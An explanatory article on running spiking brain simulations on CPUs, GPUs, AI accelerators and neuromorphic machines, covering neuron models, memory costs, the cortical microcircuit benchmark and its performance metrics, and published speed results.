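# Hardware for running large brain simulations: neuromorphic machines, GPUs and AI accelerators

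## How a brain model runs on a machine

A brain simulation is a computer model of nervous tissue that tracks the electrical state of its cells over time. Most large ones are spiking networks, in which model neurons exchange brief all-or-nothing signals at particular times, as real neurons do. Researchers run them on ordinary computers, on the graphics processors (GPUs) and other chips the AI industry buys in bulk, and on neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips or machines whose memory, processing and communication are designed for spiking networks. Special hardware is expensive to develop. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) argue that it is worth building only if it beats, in some respect, mass-produced processors running the best possible software. Whether it can depends on the computing work the simulation requires.

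### Neurons, synapses and spikes

*Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a neuron into three functional parts. Branching dendrites collect signals from other neurons. The cell body sums these signals, and if the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends an output signal along a thin fibre called the axon. This signal, called a spike, is a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts (mV) that lasts one or two milliseconds. All the spikes of one neuron look alike, so only their number and timing carry information, and a simulator can reduce each spike to the neuron's identifier and a time.

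A synapse is the junction where the axon of a sending neuron meets a receiving neuron. An arriving spike releases a chemical there, which opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane and shifts its voltage by about 1 mV, upwards at an excitatory synapse and downwards at an inhibitory one. The resting voltage is about −65 mV and the firing threshold is 20 to 30 mV higher, so about 20 to 50 spikes have to arrive close together before the neuron fires. A neuron in vertebrate cortex has plenty of possible sources for these spikes, since it often connects to more than 10,000 others.

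### The integrate-and-fire equation

The commonest model of a neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, with no spatial extent. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, an online section of the same textbook, derives it from a small electrical circuit. The cell membrane is a good insulator and stores charge, so it acts as a capacitor C. It also leaks a little, so a resistor R sits beside the capacitor. Let v be the voltage above rest. An input current I splits into a part that leaks away, v/R, and a part that charges the membrane, C dv/dt. Setting the sum of the two equal to I and multiplying by R gives

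τ dv/dt = −v + R I(t), where τ = RC.

The time constant τ is around 10 milliseconds (ms) in a typical neuron. Without input, v decays exponentially towards zero and loses 63% of its value every 10 ms. The equation doesn't produce spikes, so the model adds a rule for them. When v reaches the threshold, the neuron fires, the simulator records the time, and v drops to a reset value, often the resting one.

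A computer advances this equation in time steps of length Δt. If every incoming spike delivers its charge at once, the exact solution over one step is

v(t + Δt) = v(t) · e^(−Δt/τ) + the weights of the spikes that arrived,

where the weight of a synapse is the shift in millivolts that it causes. The exponential is the same in every step, so the simulator works it out once in advance. After that an update takes one multiplication, one addition and a comparison with the threshold.

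For example, a neuron might have τ = 10 ms, a threshold 20 mV above rest and synapses of 1 mV each, and receive six spikes in every 1 ms step. Its decay factor per step is e^(−0.1), or 0.905.

| Step | Left over after decay (mV) | Added by six spikes (mV) | v (mV above rest) | Membrane voltage (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | −59.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 6 | 11.4 | −53.6 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 6 | 16.3 | −48.7 |
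| 4 | 14.8 | 6 | 20.8 | −44.2: spike, then reset to −65 |

The neuron fires after 24 inputs. If the same inputs had arrived one per millisecond, v would have reached only 9.6 mV, and it would have leveled off at 10.5 mV even if inputs had kept arriving at that rate indefinitely. Because timing affects whether a neuron fires, simulators use finer time steps than this example does. The step is usually 0.1 ms, which requires 10,000 updates per neuron for each second of model time.

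### One cycle of a simulation

A large network spans many processor cores, each holding a share of the neurons. The cores all repeat the same cycle. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four phases: update, collocate, communicate and deliver.

In the update phase, each core advances its own neurons, as in the table, and records which of them crossed the threshold. In the network that Schöfmann and colleagues ran, neurons fired an average of 3.2 times per second, so only about one in 3,000 fired in any 0.1 ms step. The core then collocates the spikes, meaning it packs the identifiers of the neurons that fired into a short list. In the communicate phase, the cores exchange these lists. In the deliver phase, each core looks up every identifier it has received and finds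 the synapses from that neuron to its own neurons. Each synapse takes up 7 bytes in this implementation: four for the weight, one for the delay and two for the identity of the target.

The delay represents the time a real spike needs to take effect, which ranges from less than 0.1 ms to more than 10 ms depending on the distance. Each neuron therefore has a ring buffer, a circle of slots with one for each coming time step, where the core stores the weight until it is due to affect the neuron's voltage. Suppose the ring has 60 slots, numbered 0 to 59, and the simulation is at slot 57. With 0.1 ms steps, a spike with a delay of 0.5 ms is due five steps later, at 62, which wraps round to slot 2, so the core adds the weight there. When the simulation reaches slot 2, the neuron's update uses the total stored there and clears the slot for reuse.

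Delays also determine how often the cores must exchange spikes. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues tested NEST, a widely used simulator for conventional computers, on a network in which every delay was 1.5 ms (*Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, 2021). A spike in that network takes 1.5 ms to affect another neuron, so each core can run 15 steps of 0.1 ms on its own between exchanges. The microcircuit model, which represents a small patch of cortex and serves as the standard benchmark, has delays as short as 0.1 ms. It therefore needs an exchange after every step, or 10,000 per second of model time. Adding cores leaves fewer neurons on each core but does not reduce the number of exchanges, and the steps cannot run in parallel because each needs the result of the one before.

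### Why delivery strains memory

A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike to one receiving neuron through one synapse. It requires a single addition, and the rest of the work is memory access. The simulator reads the synapse, finds the target neuron's ring buffer, reads the slot and writes back the new value. It can store each sender's synapses side by side and read them in sequence, but the buffers that one spike touches lie at practically random places in memory. This is because each target receives input from thousands of senders, and no ordering of the buffers keeps every sender's targets together.

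Conventional computers handle this pattern badly. They follow what engineers call the von Neumann architecture, in which, as Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain* (2023) explains, processors are separate from the memory that holds data and instructions. On-chip memory (SRAM) is small and fast and sits beside the processor cores. External memory (DRAM) holds far more and takes much longer to reach. A CPU bridges the distance with caches, pieces of on-chip memory that keep copies of recently used data and load whole blocks of neighbouring bytes, because most programs want the neighbours next. When addresses are random the neighbours are useless and the core waits. For one type of excitatory synapse, *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations* (2019) put the memory traffic of a delivery at 220 bytes in the best case and at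 1,740 bytes if every access drags in a full block. (That study dealt with multi-compartment neurons, whose own equations are so heavy that delivery rarely exceeds 10% of the run time.)

In simulations of point neurons, spike delivery takes the largest share of the run time. Pronold and colleagues kept 125,000 neurons on each process of a supercomputer and raised the number of processes from 2 to 512. The delivery time nearly quadrupled, although no process had more neurons to simulate. When a network is spread over more processes, each process holds fewer of a given neuron's targets, so each spike leads to a different short stretch of memory. Handling these memory accesses in batches cut the total simulation time by up to half, which shows that part of the slowdown was due to software. Comparing special hardware with a CPU running old code can therefore overstate the advantage of the special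 hardware.

Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (Lee and Bruck, 2026) gathers published figures for two generations of chip manufacturing, called process nodes, which engineers name in nanometres (smaller is denser). At 45 nm, a floating-point operation took up to 3.7 picojoules, and fetching 64 bits from external memory took 1,300 or more. At 7 nm, the operation took only 1.31 picojoules, but the fetch over a conventional interface still took 1,300, so one fetch used as much energy as about 1,000 operations, up from about 350. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which places stacks of DRAM close to the processor and is standard on large AI chips, reduces the fetch to between 250 and 450 picojoules. On-chip memory has also improved less than arithmetic. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for language models,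 the energy needed for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 between the two nodes, while the energy needed to access a small block of SRAM fell by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.4. A real simulation mixes near and far accesses, so moving the memory next to the processor saves less energy than the ratio of 1,000 suggests, though it is still the largest saving available.

On-chip memory is fast but limited in capacity. Graphcore's IPU, an AI chip, has 1,472 cores, each with 624 kibibytes of SRAM. A core can access any address in its own SRAM in six clock cycles, regardless of the access pattern. The total is only about 0.9 gigabytes per chip, and Schöfmann and colleagues needed four chips to hold the microcircuit model.

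The description so far assumes fixed weights. In the brain, the strength of a synapse changes with the activity of the neurons it connects. Neuroscientists call this plasticity and regard it as a key mechanism of learning. Under many plasticity rules, a weight needs updating only when a spike arrives, so the extra work falls in the delivery phase. The core then also has to look up some of the target neuron's state, such as the time of its last spike or its membrane voltage, and write the changed weight back to memory. Learning also takes hours or days of model time, so a speed measured with fixed weights is a poor guide to how long a study of learning will take.

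### Four kinds of machine

CPUs, the general-purpose processors in laptops and supercomputers, have a modest number of powerful cores and a large external memory. They can run any neuron model at high precision, and researchers can change the model by editing the program.

AI accelerators are mass-produced processors for machine learning. The most common is the data-centre GPU, and another is the IPU. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units and is most efficient when neighbouring units perform the same operation on neighbouring data, which spike delivery seldom allows. John Paul Strachan of the Jülich Research Centre told Physics Today that hardware built for dense computation sits idle on such sparse work, or multiplies by zero. However, the huge market for GPUs pays for the newest manufacturing processes. In the comparison by Senk and colleagues, the fastest GPU was made with a 5 nm process,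 while the chip in the neuromorphic machine SpiNNaker was made with a 130 nm process.

Digital neuromorphic chips also compute the equations step by step, but with memory close to the cores and dedicated circuits for carrying spikes. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, links a million small cores, 18 to a chip, through routers that can send one spike to many destinations. Such designs are less flexible. Schöfmann and colleagues point out that SpiNNaker's designers planned for time steps of 1 ms and fixed-point arithmetic, and that Intel's Loihi chip restricts weight precision, delays and neuron dynamics. Some groups use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure, instead of manufacturing a chip.

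Analog circuits emulate neurons physically instead of computing their equations. In BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, each neuron is its own circuit, whose voltage obeys the neuron's equation, so there is no update phase or time step. The circuit's time constant is τ = RC, so designers set its speed by choosing the resistance and capacitance. Senk and colleagues say BrainScaleS runs 10,000 times faster than the brain. Spikes still travel between neurons as digital messages. Because every neuron needs physical circuitry, model size is limited, and in 2025 only a scaled-down version of the microcircuit model fitted on the system.

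The analog approach is also the oldest neuromorphic approach. Carver Mead, an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, founded and named neuromorphic engineering in the late 1980s. He had noticed that the current through a transistor at very low voltage grows exponentially with the voltage, much like the current through a nerve cell's ion channels. A few transistors could therefore imitate what a digital computer needs many operations to calculate. Mead and Misha Mahowald used this principle to build a silicon retina. Engineers later extended the term "neuromorphic" to digital machines such as SpiNNaker.

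### Brain emulation and physical emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) borrows the term "emulation" from computer science and uses it in a different sense from physical emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of description. Formally, they describe a system by its state x, a rule f that turns the present state and input into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into an output. A model simulates the system if the same inputs yield the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the system if its internal rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so no model will track one exactly, and Sandberg and Bostrom accept a model that stays within the range of what the original might have done.

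*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and adds minimum requirements for a brain emulation. It has to include nearly all the neurons, take its wiring from an accurate map of the synapses, represent the different cell types, use at least point neurons and run at the time scale of spikes. The microcircuit model does not meet the first two requirements because it covers one small patch of cortex and draws its connections at random from measured probabilities. Running it quickly shows that a machine can handle the computing load of a piece of cortex, which is much less than emulating a brain.

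A supercomputer that calculated every neuron of a fly from that fly's wiring map could meet the definition of a brain emulation without using physical emulation. A BrainScaleS chip running a random network does use physical emulation, but it doesn't emulate any particular brain. Computational neuroscientists mostly call any computed run a simulation, including runs that Sandberg and Bostrom would count as emulations.

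## Estimating the load and testing a machine on a model of cortex

Three formulas give a first estimate of the load that a spiking network puts on a machine:

- synaptic events per second = neurons × fan-out × firing rate
- synapse memory = synapses × bytes per synapse
- neuron updates per second = neurons ÷ time step

The microcircuit model has 77,169 neurons, which fire 3.2 times per second on average. Their average fan-out, the number of synapses a neuron sends to, is 3,880. All times here are in model time. With steps of 0.1 ms and the 7 bytes per synapse that Schöfmann and colleagues used, the load is as follows.

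| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events | 77,169 × 3,880 × 3.2 | 0.96 billion per second |
| Synapse memory | 77,169 × 3,880 × 7 bytes | 2.1 gigabytes |
| Neuron updates | 77,169 ÷ 0.0001 s | 0.77 billion per second |

Counts from actual runs agree with the estimate. Senk and colleagues report about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events for ten seconds of model time. A machine running in real time must process each model second of events and updates in one second, and a machine ten times faster must do so in a tenth of a second. The model needs the same amount of memory at any speed.

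The number of events depends on how often the neurons fire, while the number of updates depends only on the time step. A step of 1 ms would remove nine tenths of the updates and none of the events, but the microcircuit model needs a step shorter than 0.5 ms, the time constant with which the current from each of its synapses decays. Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) explain this limit in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network Simulation Software NEST*.

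The number of bytes per synapse depends on the software. NEST stores every weight as a 64-bit number, and the weights alone take up 2.39 gigabytes, according to *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (Dasbach, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2021). The simulator also needs ring buffers and a table for finding each sender's synapses. By the formulas of Schöfmann and colleagues, these add about a third to the synapse memory in their fastest configuration.

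Fan-out is easy to get wrong. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (Kurth, Senk and colleagues, 2021) describes the circuit as having 10,000 synapses per neuron. That is a reasonable round number for all of a cortical neuron's inputs, including those from elsewhere in the brain, but using it in the first formula would overstate the microcircuit's events by a factor of 2.6.

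### The microcircuit model

Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published the model in 2014. It represents the neurons and local synapses under one square millimetre of early sensory cortex, using connection data mainly from rats and cats. Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* that the cortex grew a thousandfold in volume from mouse to human while its local structure hardly changed, and that the patches that handle vision, hearing and movement look much alike. Neuroscientists therefore treat a small patch as a repeated unit, which is why the model covers only one.

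Cortex is layered, and the model has four layers, each with one excitatory and one inhibitory population of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

| Layer | Excitatory neurons | Inhibitory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 20,683 | 5,834 |
| 4 | 21,915 | 5,479 |
| 5 | 4,850 | 1,065 |
| 6 | 14,395 | 2,948 |

The wiring is random, with a separate connection probability for each of the 64 combinations of sending and receiving population. Call the populations X and Y, their sizes N_X and N_Y, and the probability that a given neuron in X connects to a given neuron in Y at least once C. The program picks a sender and a receiver at random, makes a synapse, and repeats this S times. Each pick hits a particular pair with probability 1/(N_X N_Y), so the pair is still unconnected at the end with probability (1 − 1/(N_X N_Y))^S. Setting this equal to 1 − C and solving for S gives

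S = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − 1/(N_X N_Y)).

Among the excitatory neurons of layer 2/3, C is about 10% and S is 45.5 million, an average of 2,200 synapses per neuron. The number each neuron receives varies, and this variation affects how much a test on the model can detect.

Each weight is the size of the current that a spike triggers. Excitatory weights average 87.8 picoamperes, or twice that from layer 4 to layer 2/3. Inhibitory weights are four times as large as the standard excitatory ones, with the opposite sign. Individual weights vary with a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. Delays average 1.5 ms for spikes from excitatory neurons and 0.75 ms for spikes from inhibitory ones. The model represents the rest of the brain only as background input. Each neuron has between 1,500 and 2,900 external synapses, depending on its population, each delivering eight randomly timed spikes per second.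 With this input, the network fires irregularly and with little synchrony, and firing rates differ between populations roughly as they do in recordings from living cortex.

Earlier models had fewer neurons, and researchers couldn't be sure which results were caused by their smaller size. If a network has N neurons and any two connect with probability p, each neuron receives about pN inputs. In local cortex, p is around 0.1 and each neuron receives thousands of inputs. A modeller who cuts N to a tenth must either cut the inputs per neuron to a tenth as well or raise p to 1, which connects every neuron to every other. Stronger synapses can compensate for the missing inputs to preserve firing rates, but Dasbach and colleagues note that the pattern of correlations between neurons can't be preserved at the same time. These correlations matter because they drive some forms of plasticity and account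 for much of the electrical signal that electrodes record from brain tissue.

One square millimetre is the smallest patch in which both the number of synapses and the connection probability are realistic, so a model of this size removes the doubt about scaling. The memory needed for larger models should also be manageable, because it grows almost in proportion to their size. According to van Albada and colleagues, about half of a cortical neuron's synapses come from within its own patch, so a larger model has only moderately more synapses per neuron.

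Kurth and colleagues claim that larger networks are easier to simulate for their size because they are less densely connected. This is doubtful except for memory use. Sparse connections spread each neuron's targets over more processors, which slowed spike delivery in tests by Pronold and colleagues. A good result on the microcircuit model is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would simulate a whole brain.

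However, the cortex model is a demanding test at its own scale. In *neuroAIx-Framework*, Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023) say it was adopted as a benchmark because it puts a realistic load on communication, computation and memory bandwidth at once.

### Real-time factor and energy per synaptic event

Senk and colleagues define two measures of performance. The real-time factor is

q = T_wall / T_model,

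where T_wall is the time that passes on the clock and T_model is the stretch of biological time that the simulation covers. A machine that needs 2.5 seconds for 10 seconds of model time has a real-time factor of 0.25 and runs four times faster than the brain. Papers often quote the inverse, 1/q, as a "speedup over real time". In parallel computing, speedup has another meaning, namely the time a job takes on one processor divided by the time it takes on many, and a large speedup of that kind is compatible with a simulation that crawls.

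The energy per synaptic event is

E_syn = ∫ P(t) dt / (T_model × Σ N_α K_α ν_α).

The integral adds up the electrical power P over T_wall. The denominator is the number of synaptic events in the run, summed over the eight populations, where N_α, K_α and ν_α are the size, average fan-out and firing rate of population α. If the power is constant, the formula reduces to power × q ÷ events per second of model time. For example, a hypothetical machine that draws 400 watts and has a real-time factor of 0.5 uses 200 joules per second of model time. Dividing by 0.96 billion events gives 0.21 microjoules per event.

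Energy per event includes the energy used to deliver spikes, update neurons and keep the machine running while it waits, all divided by the number of events. It depends heavily on the network. Earlier tests of SpiNNaker, with smaller fan-outs and 1 ms steps, had given 0.02 to 0.11 microjoules per event. Van Albada and colleagues measured 5.9 microjoules on the microcircuit model, which occupied the machine so sparsely that its fixed power was spread over far fewer events. Energy per event is therefore comparable between machines only if they run the same model.

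Making a machine faster can also increase the energy it uses per event. When Kurth and colleagues went from one computer to two, the real-time factor improved from 0.67 to 0.53, but the energy per event rose from 0.33 to 0.48 microjoules. A claim that combines the speed of one set-up with the energy of another doesn't describe any actual run.

### Procedure for a valid run

Published tests of the microcircuit model differ in their starting conditions, length, background input and recording of spikes. Senk and colleagues put together a test procedure so that future results can be compared. It starts from a public reference version of the model and uses separate runs for accuracy and for performance.

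| Setting | Accuracy run | Performance run |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up to discard | 500 ms of model time | 500 ms of model time |
| Model time | 15 minutes | at least 10 seconds |
| Spike recording | on | off |
| Random seeds | 10 | 10 |
| Result | distributions of three statistics | real-time factor and energy per synaptic event |

The warm-up gives the network time to settle. The original model drew the starting voltages of all eight populations from the same distribution, which put many neurons above threshold and caused a burst of spikes in the first step. The recipe starts each population with the average voltage and spread that it has once the network is stable, which makes the burst much smaller. Discarding the first 500 ms removes the rest of the transient.

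A test needs at least ten seconds of model time, and more on a fast machine. A machine running at twenty times real time simulates ten seconds in half a second. The power meters that Kurth and colleagues used are accurate to 5% and take one reading per second, so they would take at most one reading during such a run.

Researchers can supply the background input as a Poisson drive or a DC drive. A Poisson drive, the realistic option, delivers spikes that arrive at random and independently of one another at a fixed average rate. These external spikes would total about 1.26 billion per second, more than the network's own synaptic events. A simulator can instead draw one random number per neuron per time step for the total number of external spikes, but that still takes 0.77 billion random numbers per second. A DC drive is a constant current equal to the average of the random input. It needs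 no random numbers, and Potjans and Diesmann found that it hardly changes the network's statistics. Under the recipe, researchers can use either drive but should state which one they used.

Spike recording is off during performance runs because writing spikes to a file takes time that isn't part of the simulation. As a result, nobody inspects the output of the run that produces the main performance figure. Schöfmann and colleagues partly addressed this problem by first running every configuration with checks for overflowing spike buffers, then repeating it with the same seeds and duration but without the checks.

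The recipe requires power readings at the electrical outlet that include everything the simulation needs except room cooling. For NEST on a computer cluster, van Albada and colleagues obtained a minimum of 4.4 microjoules per event from the compute nodes alone and 5.8 when they included the network switch. Schöfmann and colleagues read the power sensors of their AI chips and left out the host computer, so their energy figure does not meet the recipe's requirements and is lower than it would be at the outlet.

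### Checking the accuracy

A wrong answer can be as fast as one likes, so a speed means little until someone has checked the output. Comparing spike times one by one is useless. Networks like this one are often chaotic, and a tiny change in a single weight can alter the times of later spikes throughout the network. Van Albada and colleagues therefore settled on three statistics, which the recipe adopts:

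- The firing rate of each neuron is its number of spikes divided by the observation time.
- The irregularity of its firing is the standard deviation of the intervals between its spikes divided by their mean. A neuron that fires like a clock scores 0, and one that fires purely at random scores about 1.
- The correlation between two neurons is the Pearson coefficient of their spike counts in successive windows of 2 ms, usually for all pairs among 200 neurons of each population. It is 0 if the neurons fire independently and 1 if their counts rise and fall exactly together.

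For each population, researchers plot the distribution of each statistic and compare it with that from a trusted reference simulator, usually NEST. Dasbach and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score, D = max |P(x) − Q(x)|, where P(x) and Q(x) are the fractions of values below x in the two simulations. Even the reference simulator gives slightly different distributions when a new random seed changes the wiring, so a machine passes if its output is no further from the reference than two reference runs with different seeds are from each other. SpiNNaker passed a similar comparison in 2018 despite its fixed-point arithmetic.

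The recipe itself asks for less. Its minimum requirement is that the curves visibly overlap, and a numerical score is welcome but optional.

### How a run can pass and still mislead

Dasbach and colleagues tested how sensitive the three statistics are. In the NEST version of the microcircuit model, they replaced each of the roughly 300 million recurrent weights with the mean of the distribution it came from, which left three distinct weight values in the network. Over 15 minutes of model time, the rates, irregularity and correlations differed from those of the original network no more than they did between two runs with different random seeds.

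The reason is the uneven wiring. An excitatory neuron in layer 2/3 receives an average of 2,200 synapses from its own population, with a standard deviation of √2,200, or about 47. The total input therefore varies between neurons by about 47 average weights. The 10% scatter of the weights adds a variation of only 0.1 × 47, or 4.7 average weights. Its variance is 1% of the variance due to the wiring, too little to notice. When Dasbach and colleagues gave every neuron in a population the same number of inputs, the replacement had a clear effect, and the firing rates bunched too closely around their average. Using two weight values per distribution, one standard deviation above and below the mean, was enough to restore the statistics.

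A machine can thus pass the test without storing individual weights. It doesn't even need to store a list of connections, because it can regenerate them from a random-number rule whenever a neuron fires, a method called procedural connectivity. This is legitimate for a study of this particular network, since the results are the same. It is misleading to use the resulting speed to predict performance on networks that learn, where the machine must store a separate weight for every synapse. Senk and colleagues concede that they rely on researchers' goodwill to use an engine that can store changeable weights, and they ask those who take the shortcut to declare it. They also point out that a mathematical theory of average activity can predict the main population statistics without simulating individual neurons, although only a direct simulation yields the full distributions.

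Short runs can also hide errors in the correlations between neurons. Dasbach and colleagues took the spikes from a simulation and moved each one to a random time, keeping each neuron's total the same. This destroys any real coordination between neurons, yet with 10 seconds of model time, the correlations in the scrambled data looked the same as those in the original. With 15 minutes, the two were clearly different. Independent neurons show some correlation by chance, typically about one over the square root of the number of time windows used to count spikes. Ten seconds contain 5,000 windows of 2 ms, which gives a chance correlation of 0.014. Fifteen minutes contain 450,000, which gives 0.0015, small enough for the model's weak correlations to stand out.

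Several well-known tests of GPUs and SpiNNaker, including the one by van Albada and colleagues, simulated only 10 seconds of model time. Their correlation checks could rule out gross errors such as false synchrony, but could not show that the machine reproduced the model's correlations. The runs were short because simulation was slow. A machine running twenty times slower than real time needs five hours to simulate 15 minutes. Even a 15-minute run is a compromise, because firing rates settle within five minutes but the distribution of correlations was still changing after 40.

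Neither measure of performance includes the time and energy needed to build the network before the simulation starts. In the NEST runs of van Albada and colleagues, building took about as much energy as simulating 10 seconds of model time. On faster machines, building can take much longer relative to the simulation. Schöfmann and colleagues needed about 134 seconds to build and compile a network that then ran through 15 minutes of model time in 40 seconds. At that speed, simulating about 50 minutes of model time takes as long as the preparation. They can save and reuse the compiled program, which helps anyone who runs the same network many times. But for a researcher who tries hundreds of different wirings for a few seconds each, construction may take more time and energy than simulation. Senk and colleagues left construction out because they considered the software too immature for a fair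 comparison, and they want future tests to include it.

### What the model leaves out

The microcircuit model has fixed weights, and adding plasticity would increase the load by an amount that depends on the machine. Van Albada and colleagues report that on SpiNNaker, a simple rule that adjusts weights according to spike timing reduced the number of neurons per core by a factor of 7, or by a factor of 2.5 when the synapses were better distributed. The input rate each neuron could receive fell by the same factors.

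The model also omits connections to other parts of the brain, apart from the background input, and any spatial arrangement of neurons within a layer. A machine can therefore do well on it without carrying spikes between distant areas. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* (2024) describes a model that adds some of the missing connections by placing a one-square-millimetre column in each area of a hemisphere and connecting the areas. This model reproduced aspects of the correlations seen in brain scans only when the connections between areas were strong enough, so omitting long-range connections affects the scientific results as well as the load on the machine.

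Other omissions matter less for choosing a machine. Cortex has several types of inhibitory neuron, but the benchmark has only one per layer. *A layered microcircuit model of somatosensory cortex* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) adds two more types, along with synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use, while keeping integrate-and-fire neurons. Senk and colleagues expect such revisions to leave the computing load much the same.

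Modelling dendrites would multiply the number of updates, because a multi-compartment neuron is divided into many coupled pieces that each need their own update. With 100 pieces per neuron, the same patch of cortex would require 77 billion updates per second instead of 0.77 billion, even if the time step and the number of synaptic events stayed the same. A machine built for delivering spikes would then lose much of its advantage.

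## Running spiking networks on CPUs and GPUs

Dedicated hardware has to compete with CPUs and GPUs, which have become much faster at simulating spiking networks. In 2018, the fastest simulation of the microcircuit model on a CPU or GPU had a real-time factor of 1.84, roughly half the speed of the brain. By 2023, a single consumer GPU had reached 0.27. Most of these results come from three programs: NEST, which runs on CPUs, and GeNN and NEST GPU, which run on GPUs.

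### NEST on many-core CPUs

NEST divides a network among processes, each with its own memory, and divides each process's work among threads that share its memory. Processes send each other spikes as messages. NEST assigns neurons to the processes in rotation, so every process gets a similar mix of active and quiet ones. It runs at most one thread per core. On a 128-core computer, each thread updates about 600 neurons of the microcircuit model and delivers the spikes that reach them.

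Kurth and colleagues tested how the placement of threads on cores affects speed. Their computer had two 64-core AMD processors, in which every four cores shared an L3 cache, the last level of on-chip memory before slow external memory. Sequential placement fills neighbouring cores first, so threads soon share a cache. Distant placement spreads them out, giving each of the first 32 threads its own L3 cache. The simulation suddenly slowed when a 33rd thread was added and two threads had to share. With distant placement, 25% of cache accesses missed, compared with 43% for sequential placement, and 64 threads were enough to run faster than real time.

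Using all 128 cores was faster still and drew less power than using 64 widely spaced cores, 0.33 kilowatts above idle compared with 0.39. Kurth and colleagues suggest that the cores spent more time waiting for memory, and a waiting core draws less power. Cache per core therefore matters as well as the number of cores when choosing a CPU for this work.

### How GeNN uses a GPU

A GPU program consists of kernels, which are functions that the CPU starts and thousands of GPU threads execute in parallel. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018) explains that GPUs have small caches and deal with slow memory by switching between groups of threads. While one group waits for data, the processor runs another that is ready. This hides the wait if enough threads have work to do.

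GeNN, which Knight and Nowotny help to develop, is a code generator. The user writes short pieces of code for the neuron's equation, threshold and reset, and GeNN turns them into a complete GPU program for that network. The program has to be compiled, but it contains nothing that the model doesn't need. GeNN supports AMD's GPUs as well as NVIDIA's.

In each time step, a neuron kernel runs one thread per neuron. The thread reads the neuron's state, advances the equation and writes the new state back. Neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, so the GPU can fetch a four-byte variable for 32 neurons in one 128-byte transfer. If a neuron crosses its threshold, its thread adds the neuron's number to a list of spikes.

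A synapse kernel then delivers the spikes. GeNN stores the synapses as a table with one row for each sending neuron and assigns a thread to each column, because assigning a thread to each spike would leave most of the GPU idle. Knight and Nowotny give the example of 10,000 neurons that each fire ten times per second. They produce only ten spikes per 0.1 ms step, but if each neuron has 1,000 targets in another population, those spikes cause 10,000 synaptic events. In this example, about 1,000 threads go through the ten rows together. In each row, a thread reads a target, a weight and a delay, and adds the weight to the right slot of the target's ring buffer. The threads read adjacent entries in the table, but their writes to the ring buffers are scattered.

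Two threads may add to the same slot at the same moment. If the slot holds 5 and both threads read it before either writes, each adds 1 and writes 6, so one input is lost. GeNN uses atomic additions, which make the hardware finish one addition before starting the other, so the result is 7. The order of the additions can vary from run to run, so the rounding errors can too. Knight and Nowotny found no effect on the statistics of the microcircuit model, though they compared only nine seconds of activity.

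### How NEST GPU differs

*Fast Simulations of Highly-Connected Spiking Cortical Models Using GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuronGPU, a program that later became NEST GPU. It handles delays at the sending neuron instead of the receiving one. The program groups each neuron's outgoing synapses by delay. A new spike stays in the sender's buffer with a counter that goes up by one at every time step. When the counter matches the delay of the next group, the spike goes onto a list for delivery, and a kernel assigns one thread to each synapse in the group. With a time step of 0.1 ms, a spike from a neuron whose synapses have delays of 0.5 and 1.5 ms would go out after 5 steps and again after 15.

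NEST GPU builds the network while the program is running, so changing the model doesn't require new code. Early versions built it in the CPU's memory and copied it over, which took about a minute for the microcircuit model. In *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (2023), Golosio, Villamar and colleagues moved construction onto the GPU and cut the time to less than a second.

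GeNN simulates faster than NEST GPU but takes longer to prepare the network. On the same RTX 4090 card, GeNN needed 8.6 seconds to generate, compile and load the network, compared with 0.5 seconds for NEST GPU. GeNN then took 0.27 seconds to simulate each second of model time, and NEST GPU took 0.47. These figures imply that NEST GPU finishes sooner if a researcher changes the model after every run and simulates less than about 40 seconds of model time each time. GeNN is faster for longer runs, and it can reuse compiled code if the model stays the same.

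### The microcircuit results from 2018 to 2023

Senk and colleagues collected the fastest published runs together with their test conditions.

| Year | Simulator | Hardware | Background input | Spikes recorded | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST 2.8 | 12 computers, two Intel Xeon CPUs each | DC | yes | 2.47 |
| 2018 | GeNN 3.2.0 | Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU | Poisson | yes | 1.84 |
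| 2021 | NeuronGPU | RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU | Poisson | no | 1.06 |
| 2021 | GeNN 4.4.0 | Titan RTX GPU | Poisson | yes | 0.70 |
| 2022 | NEST 2.14.1 | one computer, two AMD CPUs | DC | no | 0.67 |
| 2022 | NEST 2.14.1 | two such computers | DC | no | 0.53 |
| 2023 | NEST GPU | RTX 4090, a consumer GPU | DC | no | 0.39 |
| 2023 | GeNN 4.8.0 | RTX 4090 | Poisson | no | 0.27 |

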